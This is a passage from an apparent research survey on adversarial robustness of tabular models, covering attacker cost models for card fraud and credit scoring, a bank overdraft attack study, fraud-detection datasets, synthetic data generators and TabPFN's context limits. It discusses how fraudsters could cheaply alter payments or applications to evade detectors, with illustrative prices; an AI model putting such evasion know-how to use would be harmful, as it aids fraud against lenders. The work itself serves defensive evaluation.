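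Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results in *DeepTrust*, including those of their own detector of the same name, which won the first track. They entered it unofficially in the second.

| Detector | Caught, no attack | Caught, altered rows | Caught, altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
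| C-PCT | about 59% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

All five detectors did better against altered apps than against altered rows, as the worst-case argument predicts. But the worst case was a poor estimate of the damage that altered apps did. DeepTrust missed four out of five malicious apps when their rows were altered, yet altering the apps themselves hardly affected it. Some of this gap may come from differences in what the attackers knew rather than from the difficulty of building a working app.

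The ranking of the detectors also changed. C-PCT was almost useless against altered rows but came first among the official entries against altered apps. A company choosing between those entries on the first track's results would have picked SecSVM, which caught only a third as many altered apps as C-PCT. A lower bound on each detector's performance doesn't establish which detector is better, so comparing them requires tests on working apps.

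## Credit and fraud data with the attacker's costs and gains

An altered app may evade a detector and still cost more to build than it earns. Credit and fraud data make it easier to tell whether an attack is profitable, because the table usually records the amount of the loan or payment. Kireev and colleagues built a threat model based on these amounts. Including the attacker's costs and gains changed which attacks looked serious and which defences worked, although most of their prices were rough estimates.

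### A budget in money

In this threat model, every change to a column has a price, and the prices add up:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

profit = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

x is the original row, x′ is the altered row, c is the attacker's cost, and g is the attacker's gain if the model accepts x′. Unlike a distance, the cost can depend on the direction of the change, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

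Kireev and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker will spend up to a fixed sum on any row, whatever the row is worth. A utility-bounded attacker attacks only if the profit is at least a chosen margin τ. If the attacker can't change a row's gain g, the budget for that row is g − τ. With a margin of $50, the attacker would spend up to $150 on a $200 payment and wouldn't attack a $40 payment.

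The defender only needs a lower bound on the prices attackers pay, because a model that withstands attacks at those prices also withstands them at higher prices. Researchers described evasion in terms of costs in 2005, then largely switched to distances after the discovery of adversarial images.

### When the smallest change loses money

For payments, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20. Suppose a detector flags a stolen-card payment, and the thief could get it through by changing either the card type or both the device type and the email domain. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical $15 payment and to one of $267, the amount in their illustration.

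| Change | Columns changed | L2 distance | Cost | Profit on $15 | Profit on $267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card type | 1 | 1.41 | $20.00 | −$5.00 | $247.00 |
| Device type and email domain | 2 | 2.00 | $0.30 | $14.70 | $266.70 |

An attack that minimises distance would choose the new card and lose $5 on the smaller payment. An L2 budget of 1.5 would exclude the cheaper option entirely, so a robustness test with that budget would miss the change a thief is most likely to make.

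### Where the prices came from

| Dataset | Rows | What the attacker can change | Gain | Basis for the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | Account activity, such as likes and retweets | Number of followers | Estimated darknet prices for accounts |
| IEEE-CIS | 600,000 payments | Device type, email domain, card type | Payment amount | Darknet price for the card, own estimates for the rest |
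| Home Credit | 300,000 loan applications | 28 of the 33 columns used | Loan amount | Darknet price for a SIM card, own estimates for most of the rest |

In the Home Credit dataset, changing the weekday of the application costs $0.10 and changing a phone number costs $10. Temporarily transferring a car to the applicant costs $100, and a fake diploma costs $1,000. Each extra dollar of income costs $1, which is hard to defend because the price of a forged payslip doesn't depend on the income it shows. Kireev and colleagues included income mainly to show that their method handles numerical columns.

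The most elaborate price is for credit scores. Some borrowers pay a person with good credit to share an account with them, a practice known as piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the borrower's score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, though no distance would treat the two changes as equal. But the $10,000 is only an example, and nobody outside the agencies knows how they compute their scores.

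The gains have problems too. TwitterBot measures gains in followers and costs in dollars, so subtracting one from the other assumes that a follower is worth a dollar. On Home Credit, the average profit per successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000, which is implausible for a consumer lender. The loan amounts are probably in another currency. The gain also equals the whole loan, which fits a fraudster who never repays but not an applicant who misstates some details and intends to repay.

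### What the attacks earned

The attack changes one column at a time, choosing the change that most improves the model's score per dollar. Kireev and colleagues ran it against logistic regression, decision trees (XGBoost) and TabNet. The table shows the attack's success rates, averaged over the three models, on rows they had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Must break even | No limit |
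|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

On TwitterBot, requiring the attacker to break even eliminates three quarters of the successful attacks. Reporting only the 87% would greatly exaggerate the threat, though the size of the drop depends on what a follower is worth. On IEEE-CIS, the same requirement makes almost no difference because few payments are worth less than the attack costs.

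The IEEE-CIS results also show how sensitive the success rate can be to the price of a stolen card. A $10 budget can't cover a $20 card, so the 45.3% success rate comes entirely from changing the device and email domain, which costs at most 30 cents. If stolen cards fell below $9.70, the budget would cover all three changes and the success rate would rise to about 57%.

The 68.2% figure is probably an error. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget already allows them, and removing the limit shouldn't help. Broader versions of the same search reached only about 56% without a limit.

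The averages combine very different results across models. Against TabNet on IEEE-CIS, nearly every attack succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before any attack.

### Whether there is anything to defend

Kireev and colleagues also trained models with every attackable column blanked out. An attacker cannot change such a model's predictions, so a defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than that model.

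| Dataset | Accuracy with all columns | Accuracy without attackable columns | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home Credit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On TwitterBot, the operator could drop the columns and lose only 0.2 points of accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues tested no defences on it. Checking for this takes one extra training run, which anyone choosing a dataset for research on defences could do before running an attack.

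On the other two datasets, they compared adversarial training that used the same budget for every row with training that used a larger budget for more valuable rows. Each method worked against the attacker it was designed for. But on Home Credit, training with the fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers, and some settings raised their profit. Training with value-based budgets helped against both kinds of attacker. One such model cut the attack success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy by concentrating its protection on the largest loans.

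These tests kept the attacker's gain fixed. A further experiment also let attackers raise the payment amount, but each extra dollar of gain cost them a dollar, so a larger payment brought no extra profit. Even so, the value-based defence became less predictable, and models trained for stronger protection were sometimes less robust. The case where a thief can increase a payment at little cost remains untested.

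### Overdrafts at a Luxembourg bank

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), the attacker does choose the amount. The study tested a random forest that BGL BNP Paribas had built to approve or reject overdrafts. Simonetto later used records from the same bank. The model has 46 input columns, and the attacker can change 16 of them. The data covers 400,000 requests over 30 months, and the model is 80% accurate on the test set.

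Three existing attacks changed the model's decision for 17% to 80% of requests, but every altered row broke the bank's rules. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore designed CoEvA2, a genetic search and forerunner of MOEVA. It looks for rows that minimise

1,000 × rule violations + 100 × (1/overdraft amount) + 2 × probability of the correct class + distance.

The weights reflect the bank's priorities, with valid rows first and large overdrafts second. The search started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. An attack counted as a full success only if it produced an approved overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units.

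| What counts as success | Share of the 4,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The model changes its decision | 27.1% |
| The row also obeys the rules | 17.2% |
| The overdraft also exceeds 1,000 | 8.45% |

Requiring overdrafts to be large enough to be worthwhile halved the attack's success rate. When Ghamizi and colleagues removed the reward for large overdrafts, the search found valid approvals for 18.8% of the requests, but none exceeded 1,000, which was too small for the study to count. A conventional evaluation would still have ranked this version higher.

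With the reward in place, the search quickly raised successful requests to the largest overdraft the system allows. The success rate doesn't capture this, because an overdraft of 1,001 counts the same as one at the maximum. It measures how often an attacker can obtain a substantial sum, but not how much the bank would lose or how much the attacker spends.

After retraining on 4,000 adversarial examples, the bank's model resisted CoEvA2 on 4,000 new requests. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because a model that rejected every request would have done equally well, and Ghamizi and colleagues don't report how the retraining affected decisions on ordinary requests.

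*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) comes closer to measuring the lender's loss. Expected loss is the probability of default, times the amount owed, times the share of it that the lender can't recover. FGSM and PGD, with a distance budget of 0.05, raised expected loss by about 5%. But these attacks count any misclassification as a success, so they also make good borrowers look bad, which no applicant wants. If the probability of default comes from the attacked model, those borrowers increase the reported loss even though they will repay. Measuring the lender's loss requires the true outcomes and attacks aimed at getting approved.

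### When people check the cases

Imperceptibility is hard to define for tabular data, and Kireev and colleagues argue that it may not matter. A thief who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and gets it approved has succeeded, even if the change is easy to see.

Other researchers take the opposite view because people review many financial decisions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), which introduced LowProFool, argues that an altered loan application must still look credible to an expert. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) applies the idea to fraud by steering changes away from the fields that operators check most often. Those checks are a better guide to what people notice than LowProFool's rule of favouring columns that correlate weakly with the outcome, because a reviewer may well check a column that the model barely uses.

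How much an attacker risks by submitting an odd-looking application depends on which cases staff review. At BGL BNP Paribas, staff look only at requests that the model rejects. A successful attack produces an approval, so nobody inspects it before the money leaves the bank. The risk is greater at a lender that also checks a sample of approvals.

The threat model can include that risk. Let q be the chance that a reviewer stops the payment. The expected profit is then

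(1 − q) × g − c,

ignoring any penalty for being caught. Return to the $267 payment and suppose that reviewers would stop half of the payments with an unfamiliar device and email domain, but only 10% of those with a new card. The cheap change now earns $133.20 on average, and the new card earns $220.30. Human review has reversed the order, and the less conspicuous attack pays better. To estimate q, researchers need records of which cases people reviewed and what they caught.

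### Changes the attacker cannot make directly

Card fraud poses a further difficulty because the model relies heavily on columns that the bank computes from earlier payments. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tackled this at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They change only the raw payment in each attack, then calculate how that changes the computed columns.

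Suppose payments on a stolen card total $1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of $100. If the thief lowers that payment to $50, the total falls to $1,150. If the thief switches to another stolen card, the count of recent payments goes back to 1. An attack that edited the count directly, say from 5 to 12, would need seven other payments to have happened at the right time.

The effects of changing a payment's time are harder to calculate, because the change alters which earlier payments fall within the past hour or day. Recomputing everything would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues estimated them. They used average values by hour for busy merchants and trained models to predict the changes for less active cards and merchants. They dropped the columns they couldn't estimate well, which didn't noticeably reduce the detector's performance.

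The data came from a payment network and contained about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Experts had designed about 250 of the columns for a production system. The detector caught 58% of the fraud at a setting that flagged 1% of legitimate payments.

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and set these costs, in points out of 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
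| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Random search succeeded on 20% to 80% of the fraudulent payments it attacked, depending on the attacker's budget. The success rate jumped once the attacker could afford a new card. Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderately strong attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary detector did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained detectors performed much better. Adversarial training also reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

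Kireev and colleagues also treat a new card as the expensive part, but in their IEEE-CIS experiment it costs 200 times as much as the cheapest change, compared with 11 to 16 times at Feedzai. Melo and colleagues call their values illustrative. They also account for the attacker's gain only through the cost of changing the payment amount, so fooling the detector on a $20 payment counts as much as on a $2,000 one.

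Feedzai's price for changing the transaction amount includes the cost of trial and error, since failed attempts can get cards blocked. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker query the model for free. If ten failed attempts each lost the attacker a $20 card, the $200 loss would exceed the average profit of $125 against TabNet. A thief could save money by practising on a substitute model, and *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that adversarial examples transfer between card-fraud models.

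### What popular public datasets leave out

Researchers outside a bank can rarely repeat Feedzai's experiment, because the best-known public datasets lack the necessary information.

The European card-fraud dataset contains 284,807 payments from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. It gives the time and amount of each payment, but its other 28 input columns are principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original columns:

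v = W(x − μ).

Here x is the original row, μ the column averages and W the weights, which the publishers kept private. Changing one original column usually shifts many components, by amounts that only someone with W can calculate. An attack that edits one component may therefore require changes to dozens of original columns, including some that only the bank controls.

Researchers can still limit the distance between two rows of components, so standard attacks run easily. But they can't hold the card's history fixed, keep a total equal to the sum of its parts or estimate the price of a new device, because they don't know which components contain this information. The payment amount tells them the attacker's gain, but they don't have the costs to subtract from it.

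IEEE-CIS is better, since it names the device type, email domain and card type. But 339 of its columns are labeled only with V and a number, and others are counts with masked meanings. This helps explain why Kireev and colleagues priced only three columns. They also treated these as independent of all other columns. On a real system, a new card would reset counts tied to the old one, as it does in Feedzai's experiment. An attack that changes the card type but not those counts may produce a record of a payment that could never happen.

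German Credit has readable columns and records the loan amount, but it has only 1,000 rows, 300 of them bad loans. A test set with one fifth of the rows contains about 60 bad loans. If the model catches half of them, 30 remain to attack, and an attack success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The attacker's average profit is even less certain because it depends heavily on a few large loans, the largest of which is nearly eight times the median.

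| Dataset | Gain | Costs | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card fraud | Payment amount | Cannot be estimated for the components | Unknown for the components |
| IEEE-CIS | Payment amount | Possible for a few columns | Mostly hidden |
| German Credit | Loan amount, in marks | Rough guesses at decades-old prices | Partly clear |
| Home Credit | Loan amount, currency unclear | Possible for most columns used | Partly clear, but the external scores are unexplained |

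Lending Club is a better starting point for credit because its columns are readable and its rules are documented, but researchers would still have to estimate the attacker's costs. They would have to do so even if they restricted attacks to the columns an applicant controls, as Niewzwaag and colleagues did, because a forged income and a different loan purpose can be equally far from the true values but differ greatly in cost.

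*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit risk, argues that a changed prediction isn't enough to count as a successful attack on a fraud detector. Its question is whether an attacker limited to realistic changes could still evade the detector. Researchers can't answer that when the columns' meanings are hidden.

### Private data and the problem of checking it

Private data solves many of these problems. Bank staff know which columns a customer controls and how the system computes the rest, and fraud investigators have some idea of what criminals pay. Ghamizi and colleagues could use the bank's actual rules, and Melo and colleagues could trace how a changed payment affects columns built for production.

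Outsiders, however, can't verify the results. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from naming the bank's columns or rules, and even the examples in their paper are substitutes. The success rate depends on whether an attacker could really change those 16 columns, which nobody else can judge. Feedzai's data is also proprietary, and the company sells the kind of system it tested. That isn't evidence of bias, but an independent team can't rerun the experiment with other costs.

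There are also few studies on private data to compare. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an attack that learns by trial and error, reports that the main earlier studies of attacks on card-fraud detection all targeted the same system, BankSealer. Any agreement between their results may therefore reflect BankSealer more than banks' fraud detection in general.

Public data is better for comparing attacks, because other researchers can find mistakes and try different prices. A bank's own data is much more informative for deciding whether that bank is at risk. Both are needed, because the advice about defences in Simonetto's thesis did not carry over reliably from one to the other.

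Companies could make private results easier to check without releasing customers' records. Ghamizi and colleagues published their code with a version for Lending Club, which lets others test the method but not the bank's result. A company could also publish its cost estimates, the formulas for its computed columns and the attack's success rate under several sets of prices. Outside auditors could verify the figures under a confidentiality agreement. Some companies might also release synthetic records, provided they preserve the links between a payment and the columns computed from it.

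## Generated records in place of real ones

In 2022, Feedzai released synthetic, or generated, records, which are rows sampled from a statistical or neural model fitted to real records. Staged network traffic at least consists of real packets that crossed a real network, but a generated loan application does not come from a real customer. Nobody repaid or defaulted on the loan, so the model generated the outcome too.

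How closely generated rows must match real ones depends on their use. Rows added to a training set only have to improve the model, which researchers can check by testing it on real rows. Rows that replace private records in a test must be similar enough to the originals that an attack would work equally well on both. Rows for an invented problem, in which researchers know the true boundary between the classes, need not resemble any real data.

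### How often generators break the rules

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generators on six datasets with known rules. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train one network to produce rows and another to tell them from real ones. TVAE learns to compress each row into a short code and rebuild the row from it, so new codes give new rows. GOGGLE learns which columns depend on each other. The table shows the percentage of generated rows that broke at least one rule.

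| Dataset | Rules | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 8 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| WiDS (diabetes) | 31 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 78.2 |
| Lending Club | 4 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 7 | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 55.5 | 47.3 |
| Steel plate faults | 4 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| News popularity | 5 | 45.6 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 44.8 |

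This WiDS comes from a later edition of the competition that supplied the survival data in TabularBench.

The near-total failure on WiDS is partly due to the number of rules a row must satisfy, which is 31. The average CTGAN row broke 21.6% of them, or about seven. If a row broke each rule independently with that probability, its chance of satisfying them all would be 0.784³¹, or about 0.05%. One rule requires a patient's highest haemoglobin reading to be at least as large as the lowest. In about 60% of the real rows the two are nearly equal, so a small error in either can put them in the wrong order.

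The low figures for Lending Club are probably underestimates, because Stoian and colleagues checked only linear inequalities. Simonetto and colleagues list ten relations for their version of the data, seven of them non-linear. A generator that produces the monthly instalment as a separate number will almost never match the formula for it exactly.

Common tests of fidelity miss broken rules because they compare one column at a time. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how far the values in a generated column would have to move to match the real column. For CTGAN on WiDS, the average distance was 0.05 when 99.9% of the rows broke a rule, and it was still 0.05 after a repair had fixed them all. Similarly, if each column of a real table of borrowers is shuffled separately, every column keeps the same values, but some borrowers end up with more open accounts than total accounts.

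### Repairing a row by hand

Stoian and colleagues prevent violations by adding a constraint layer to the end of the generator. The layer goes through the columns in a fixed order. For each column, it calculates the lowest and highest values the rules allow, given the columns already set, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest allowed one. An early choice could leave no valid value for a later column, so the layer first combines the rules to find what they imply for the earlier columns.

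Suppose a hypothetical lender accepts only people with at least two open credit accounts. With t for all accounts and o for open ones, the rules are

t − o ≥ 0 and o − 2 ≥ 0.

Adding them removes o and gives t − 2 ≥ 0. A generator now produces an applicant with one account in total, four of them open. The layer repairs the row in two steps:

1. The total must be at least 2, so it rises from 1 to 2.
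2. The number of open accounts must be at least 2 and at most the total, so it falls from 4 to 2.

Without the derived rule, the total would have stayed at 1, and the number of open accounts would have had to be both at least 2 and at most 1.

If the layer sets the open accounts first, they stay at 4 and the total rises to 4. Both repairs are valid and minimal, in that neither column can move closer to its generated value without moving the other further from its own. The order therefore determines whether this applicant has two accounts or four. Stoian and colleagues suggest starting with the columns that the generator reproduces best.

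Every row from a generator with the layer satisfied the rules. Training with the layer also usually made the data more useful. For example, the average F1 score on real data rose from 0.344 to 0.409 for classifiers trained on GOGGLE's rows. Adding the layer only after training changed F1 by at most 0.005. But the rows were still unrealistic enough for other classifiers to tell them from real ones, with an average ROC AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 even when the generator had trained with the layer.

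The original layer also can't express a rule such as "the loan runs for 36 or 60 months", because linear inequalities that allow both values also allow everything in between. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends it to rules that permit several separate ranges. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to find the rules, including equations and forbidden combinations of categories. Its definition of a rule covers one row at a time, so it excludes rules that compare rows, such as one based on the number of payments on the same card in the past hour.

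### Why the starting row has to be possible

An attack that respects every constraint can still give a meaningless result if it starts from an impossible row. Suppose a generated applicant has 12 open accounts but only 9 accounts in total, and both numbers come from a credit bureau, so the attacker can't change them. The attack raises the declared income and keeps it consistent with every other column. The altered row is still impossible because of the account numbers, which the attack didn't change.

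How much this matters depends on the scoring. In a hypothetical test, a model correctly classifies 1,000 generated rows, but 400 of them are impossible because they break a rule in fixed columns. The attack then makes the model misclassify 300 of the 600 possible rows and 360 of the 400 impossible ones.

| Treatment of the impossible rows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks, as TabularBench would | 30% |
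| Check only the rules that involve altered columns | 66% |
| Remove them before the attack | 50% |

The first method makes the model appear to resist attacks that could never have counted as successful, and the second counts successful attacks on applicants who can't exist. If the attacker can change the account columns, the attack has to use part of its budget to correct the generator's mistake.

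Removing impossible rows is the best of these options, but it can discard most of the data and bias the sample. With TVAE on WiDS, researchers would need to generate about a million rows to keep a thousand. Those thousand would probably include too many patients whose highest and lowest readings are far apart, because the generator can most easily put those readings in the right order. Repairing the rows keeps all of them, but it can move a row across the true boundary between the classes without changing its label, so a correct prediction might be counted as a mistake.

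### Enlarging the training set

These problems matter less in training, provided the test uses real rows. Simonetto and colleagues excluded simulated data when choosing their datasets but used generated rows to train many of their models. For each dataset, they generated 100 times as many rows as the original had, which came to 1,143,000 for URL. Every training batch combined real rows with an equal number of generated ones. In adversarial training, they attacked some rows of each kind. They used only real rows in the final tests, so a bad generator could make a model worse without distorting the test results.

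They used the same five generators as Stoian and colleagues, and Cutmix, which builds a row by taking half the columns from one real row and the remaining columns from another of the same class. The table shows how often RLN, one of their five network designs, recognised the attacked class under attack. These models had no adversarial training.

| Added rows | URL | CTU | Lending Club | WiDS (survival) |
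|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% |
| CTGAN | 21.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| WGAN | 21.4% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 57.4% |
| TVAE | 8.1% | 93.2% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| TableGAN | 3.9% | 81.4% | 0.1% | 58.9% |
| GOGGLE | 3.9% | not reported | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| Cutmix | 8.6% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 58.7% |

CTGAN's rows doubled the score on URL and cost almost 14 points on WiDS. Nothing helped on Lending Club.

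With adversarial training, the effect also depended on the network. On Lending Club, GOGGLE's rows raised VIME's score under attack from 10.4% to 53.2% but cut RLN's from 63.0% to 32.0%. Cutmix was the best choice in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, although it is the simplest method and does nothing to keep columns consistent. A generator's realism therefore does not reliably predict whether its rows will make a model more robust.

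Some large gains under attack hide worse performance on unaltered data. On URL, adding Cutmix rows raised TabNet's score under attack from 11.0% to 89.3% without adversarial training, but its accuracy on unaltered addresses fell from 94.6% to 86.0%. The published recall implies that false alarms rose from about 5% of legitimate addresses to about 24%.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to explain why some models trained on WGAN's rows collapsed on Lending Club, giving every loan the same answer. They found nothing distinctive about the rows, and a classifier trained to separate them from TableGAN's did no better than chance. The cause is probably how TabNet was trained, since the detailed results show that all the collapsed Lending Club models are TabNets and that one of them had trained on no generated rows.

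### Replacing private records: Bank Account Fraud

A company that can't release its customers' records has a stronger reason to generate substitutes. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, published six Bank Account Fraud datasets based on online account applications at a large bank. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, then quickly use up the credit line. Each dataset has a million rows and 30 main columns, with about 1% fraud. The bank had screened applicants only for legal and basic business requirements, so the datasets cover a wider pool of applicants than Lending Club's data on approved loans.

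To protect the applicants, Jesus and colleagues kept only the most useful and readable columns, added random noise to the data, and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained CTGAN on the altered data, so it never had exact records to copy. They excluded generated rows that matched a real one and kept the generator private. Excluding exact matches is weak protection by itself, since a row that differs from a real one in a single column would pass. They also considered generators with a formal privacy guarantee built into training, but those produced data of little use.

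They were unusually open about what was lost by replacing real records with generated ones. The table shows the share of fraud that a detector caught when it was allowed to flag 5% of legitimate applications.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | Real rows | 75.4% |
| Generated rows | Real rows | 62.7% |
| Generated rows | Generated rows | 56.0% |
| Real rows | Generated rows | 37.2% |

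The generated rows are fairly good for training, since a detector trained on them still caught most real fraud. They are much worse for testing. A detector trained on real applications caught only half as much generated fraud as real fraud, so generated fraud must look quite different from real fraud. In the generated data, the two columns most strongly correlated with fraud also lost about half their correlation, which fell from 0.090 to 0.050 for one and from 0.089 to 0.037 for the other. A model trained on the generated data will probably rely less on those columns, which changes what an attacker has to alter.

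How Jesus and colleagues chose their generator may have contributed. They trained 70 generators and chose the one whose rows gave the best fraud detection when a model was trained and tested on them. This favours generators that produce easily recognised fraud, whether or not it resembles the bank's real fraud.

These datasets also have a column that records how often applications come from a given postcode. In the original data, this value depended on other people's applications. CTGAN generates each row separately, so researchers can't recompute the value when an attacker changes the address.

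None of this shows whether attacks succeed more or less often on the generated rows. Feedzai could run the same attack on the real and generated tables and publish both success rates, as it did for detection. Until then, the datasets are useful for developing attacks on applications with readable columns, but a success rate measured on them is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed at the bank.

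Generated data also lets its publishers control the difficulty. In one variant, Jesus and colleagues added two invented columns that help identify fraud in one age group for six months and then stop helping, much as a real signal fades once fraudsters learn to avoid it. The best detectors on the basic dataset were not necessarily the best on this one. Real records rarely allow such a clean comparison because many things change at once.

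### Problems with a known boundary

With real data, nobody knows the exact boundary between the classes, so researchers usually assume that a small change to a record leaves its true class intact. With generated data, they can check this assumption because they define the boundary themselves.

Take two equally common classes, A and B, and five independent columns. In every column, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The best possible rule adds up the five columns and answers A if the sum is positive. An attacker who can change each column by ε can move the sum by 5ε, so a model that has learned the true boundary has a robust accuracy of

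Φ(√5 × (1 − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the true boundary | 98.7% | 95.3% | 86.8% | 50.0% |

A robust accuracy of 50% at a budget of 1 would look very poor on a real dataset, but here the model has nothing left to learn. Many of the attack's successes are also not errors by the model. If a row starts with 1 in every column and the attacker lowers each value by 1.2, the new row has only a 12% chance of belonging to class A. The model is right to predict B for the new row, but scoring against the original label counts that prediction as a successful attack.

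Scholten's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, used both generated and real data. TabPFN is a large pretrained model that reads a table's labelled rows and classifies new ones without further training. The generated datasets came from a standard function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Most had five numerical columns, and none had constraints.

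On the generated data, TabPFN resisted FGSM better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, but this advantage largely disappeared under PGD. With more columns, PGD needed smaller changes to make TabPFN misclassify a row. Scholten attributes this to the larger space available to the attacker. However, the scikit-learn function also mixes the columns at random, so tables with five and 25 columns differ in more than their number of columns. Comparing TabPFN's predictions with the true class boundary would show whether the model had become less robust or whether smaller changes now moved a row into a different true class. Scholten could have done this, since the function's method for generating data is public, but scored every attack against the original label.

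The results on real data were different. On the 142 test rows of BreastCancer, TabPFN looked much more robust than the linear models, even under PGD. At a budget of 0.5 standard deviations per column, PGD found adversarial examples for only 24 rows. Scholten then tested TabPFN on the 94 examples that had fooled logistic regression, and it misclassified 91. TabPFN had already been wrong about three test rows before any attack, so at least 88 of these mistakes were new, which means the direct attack had missed most of the rows that could be altered to fool the model.

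A researcher using only the generated data could have concluded that PGD was strong enough to test TabPFN. Adversarial examples from the linear models were also very effective against TabPFN on the spam email dataset Spambase, but at small budgets they worked less than half the time on the radar dataset Ionosphere. With generated data, researchers can tell when a model's changed answer is correct, but they still need to test an attack that works well there on real rows.

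## Tabular foundation models: size limits and overlap with pretraining data

TabPFN, the pretrained model in Scholten's thesis, is the best-known tabular foundation model. Ordinary models such as XGBoost fit their parameters from scratch to each new table's training rows. A foundation model has already learned from a huge number of other tables how to predict from labelled examples. For a new table, it only needs the labelled rows, called the context, and the row to classify, called the query, as input.

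Tabular foundation models raise new issues when choosing a dataset. The context has to fit within the model's size limits, an attacker may be able to tamper with it, and the model's pretraining data may already include a public dataset used in the test.

### How context rows decide a prediction

Most tabular foundation models learn from synthetic tables. A program generates relations between columns, samples rows that follow them and hides some of the labels, which the model learns to predict. *TabSTAR* (Arazi, Shapira and Reichart, 2025) reports that TabPFNv2 was trained on 130 million such tables.

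*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it took a weighted vote over the labels of the context rows, with more weight for rows it treats as similar to the query. Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. TabICLv2, from another model family, behaves as if it averaged the rows of each class and chose the class with the nearest average.

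Suppose a model classifies a loan application by giving three past loans weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The first borrower repaid and the other two defaulted, so the model predicts default by 0.55 to 0.45. The applicant could reverse the prediction by altering the application until the repaid loan's weight exceeds 0.5. Someone with access to the lender's records could instead relabel one of the defaulted loans as repaid.

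### How much data fits

The limits have risen quickly. The table gives the figures in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops TabPFN.

| Version | Released | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFNv2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
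| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

A model can't always handle its maximum number of rows and its maximum number of columns together. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the model's limits as a million rows with 200 columns, 100,000 with 2,000, or 1,000 with 20,000. The TabPFN-3.5 technical report states that the model can take a million rows and 6,000 columns at once, which would be six billion cells. But Prior Labs warns in its online documentation that the two limits trade off, and its hosted service accepts at most 200 million cells per context.

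Several security datasets that were too large in 2025 now fit.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | TabPFNv2 | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 11,430 | 63 | Training set fits | Fits |
| WiDS (survival) | 91,713 | 186 | Needs subsampling | Fits |
| Lending Club | 1,220,092 | 28 | Needs subsampling | Fits if a fifth is held out for testing |
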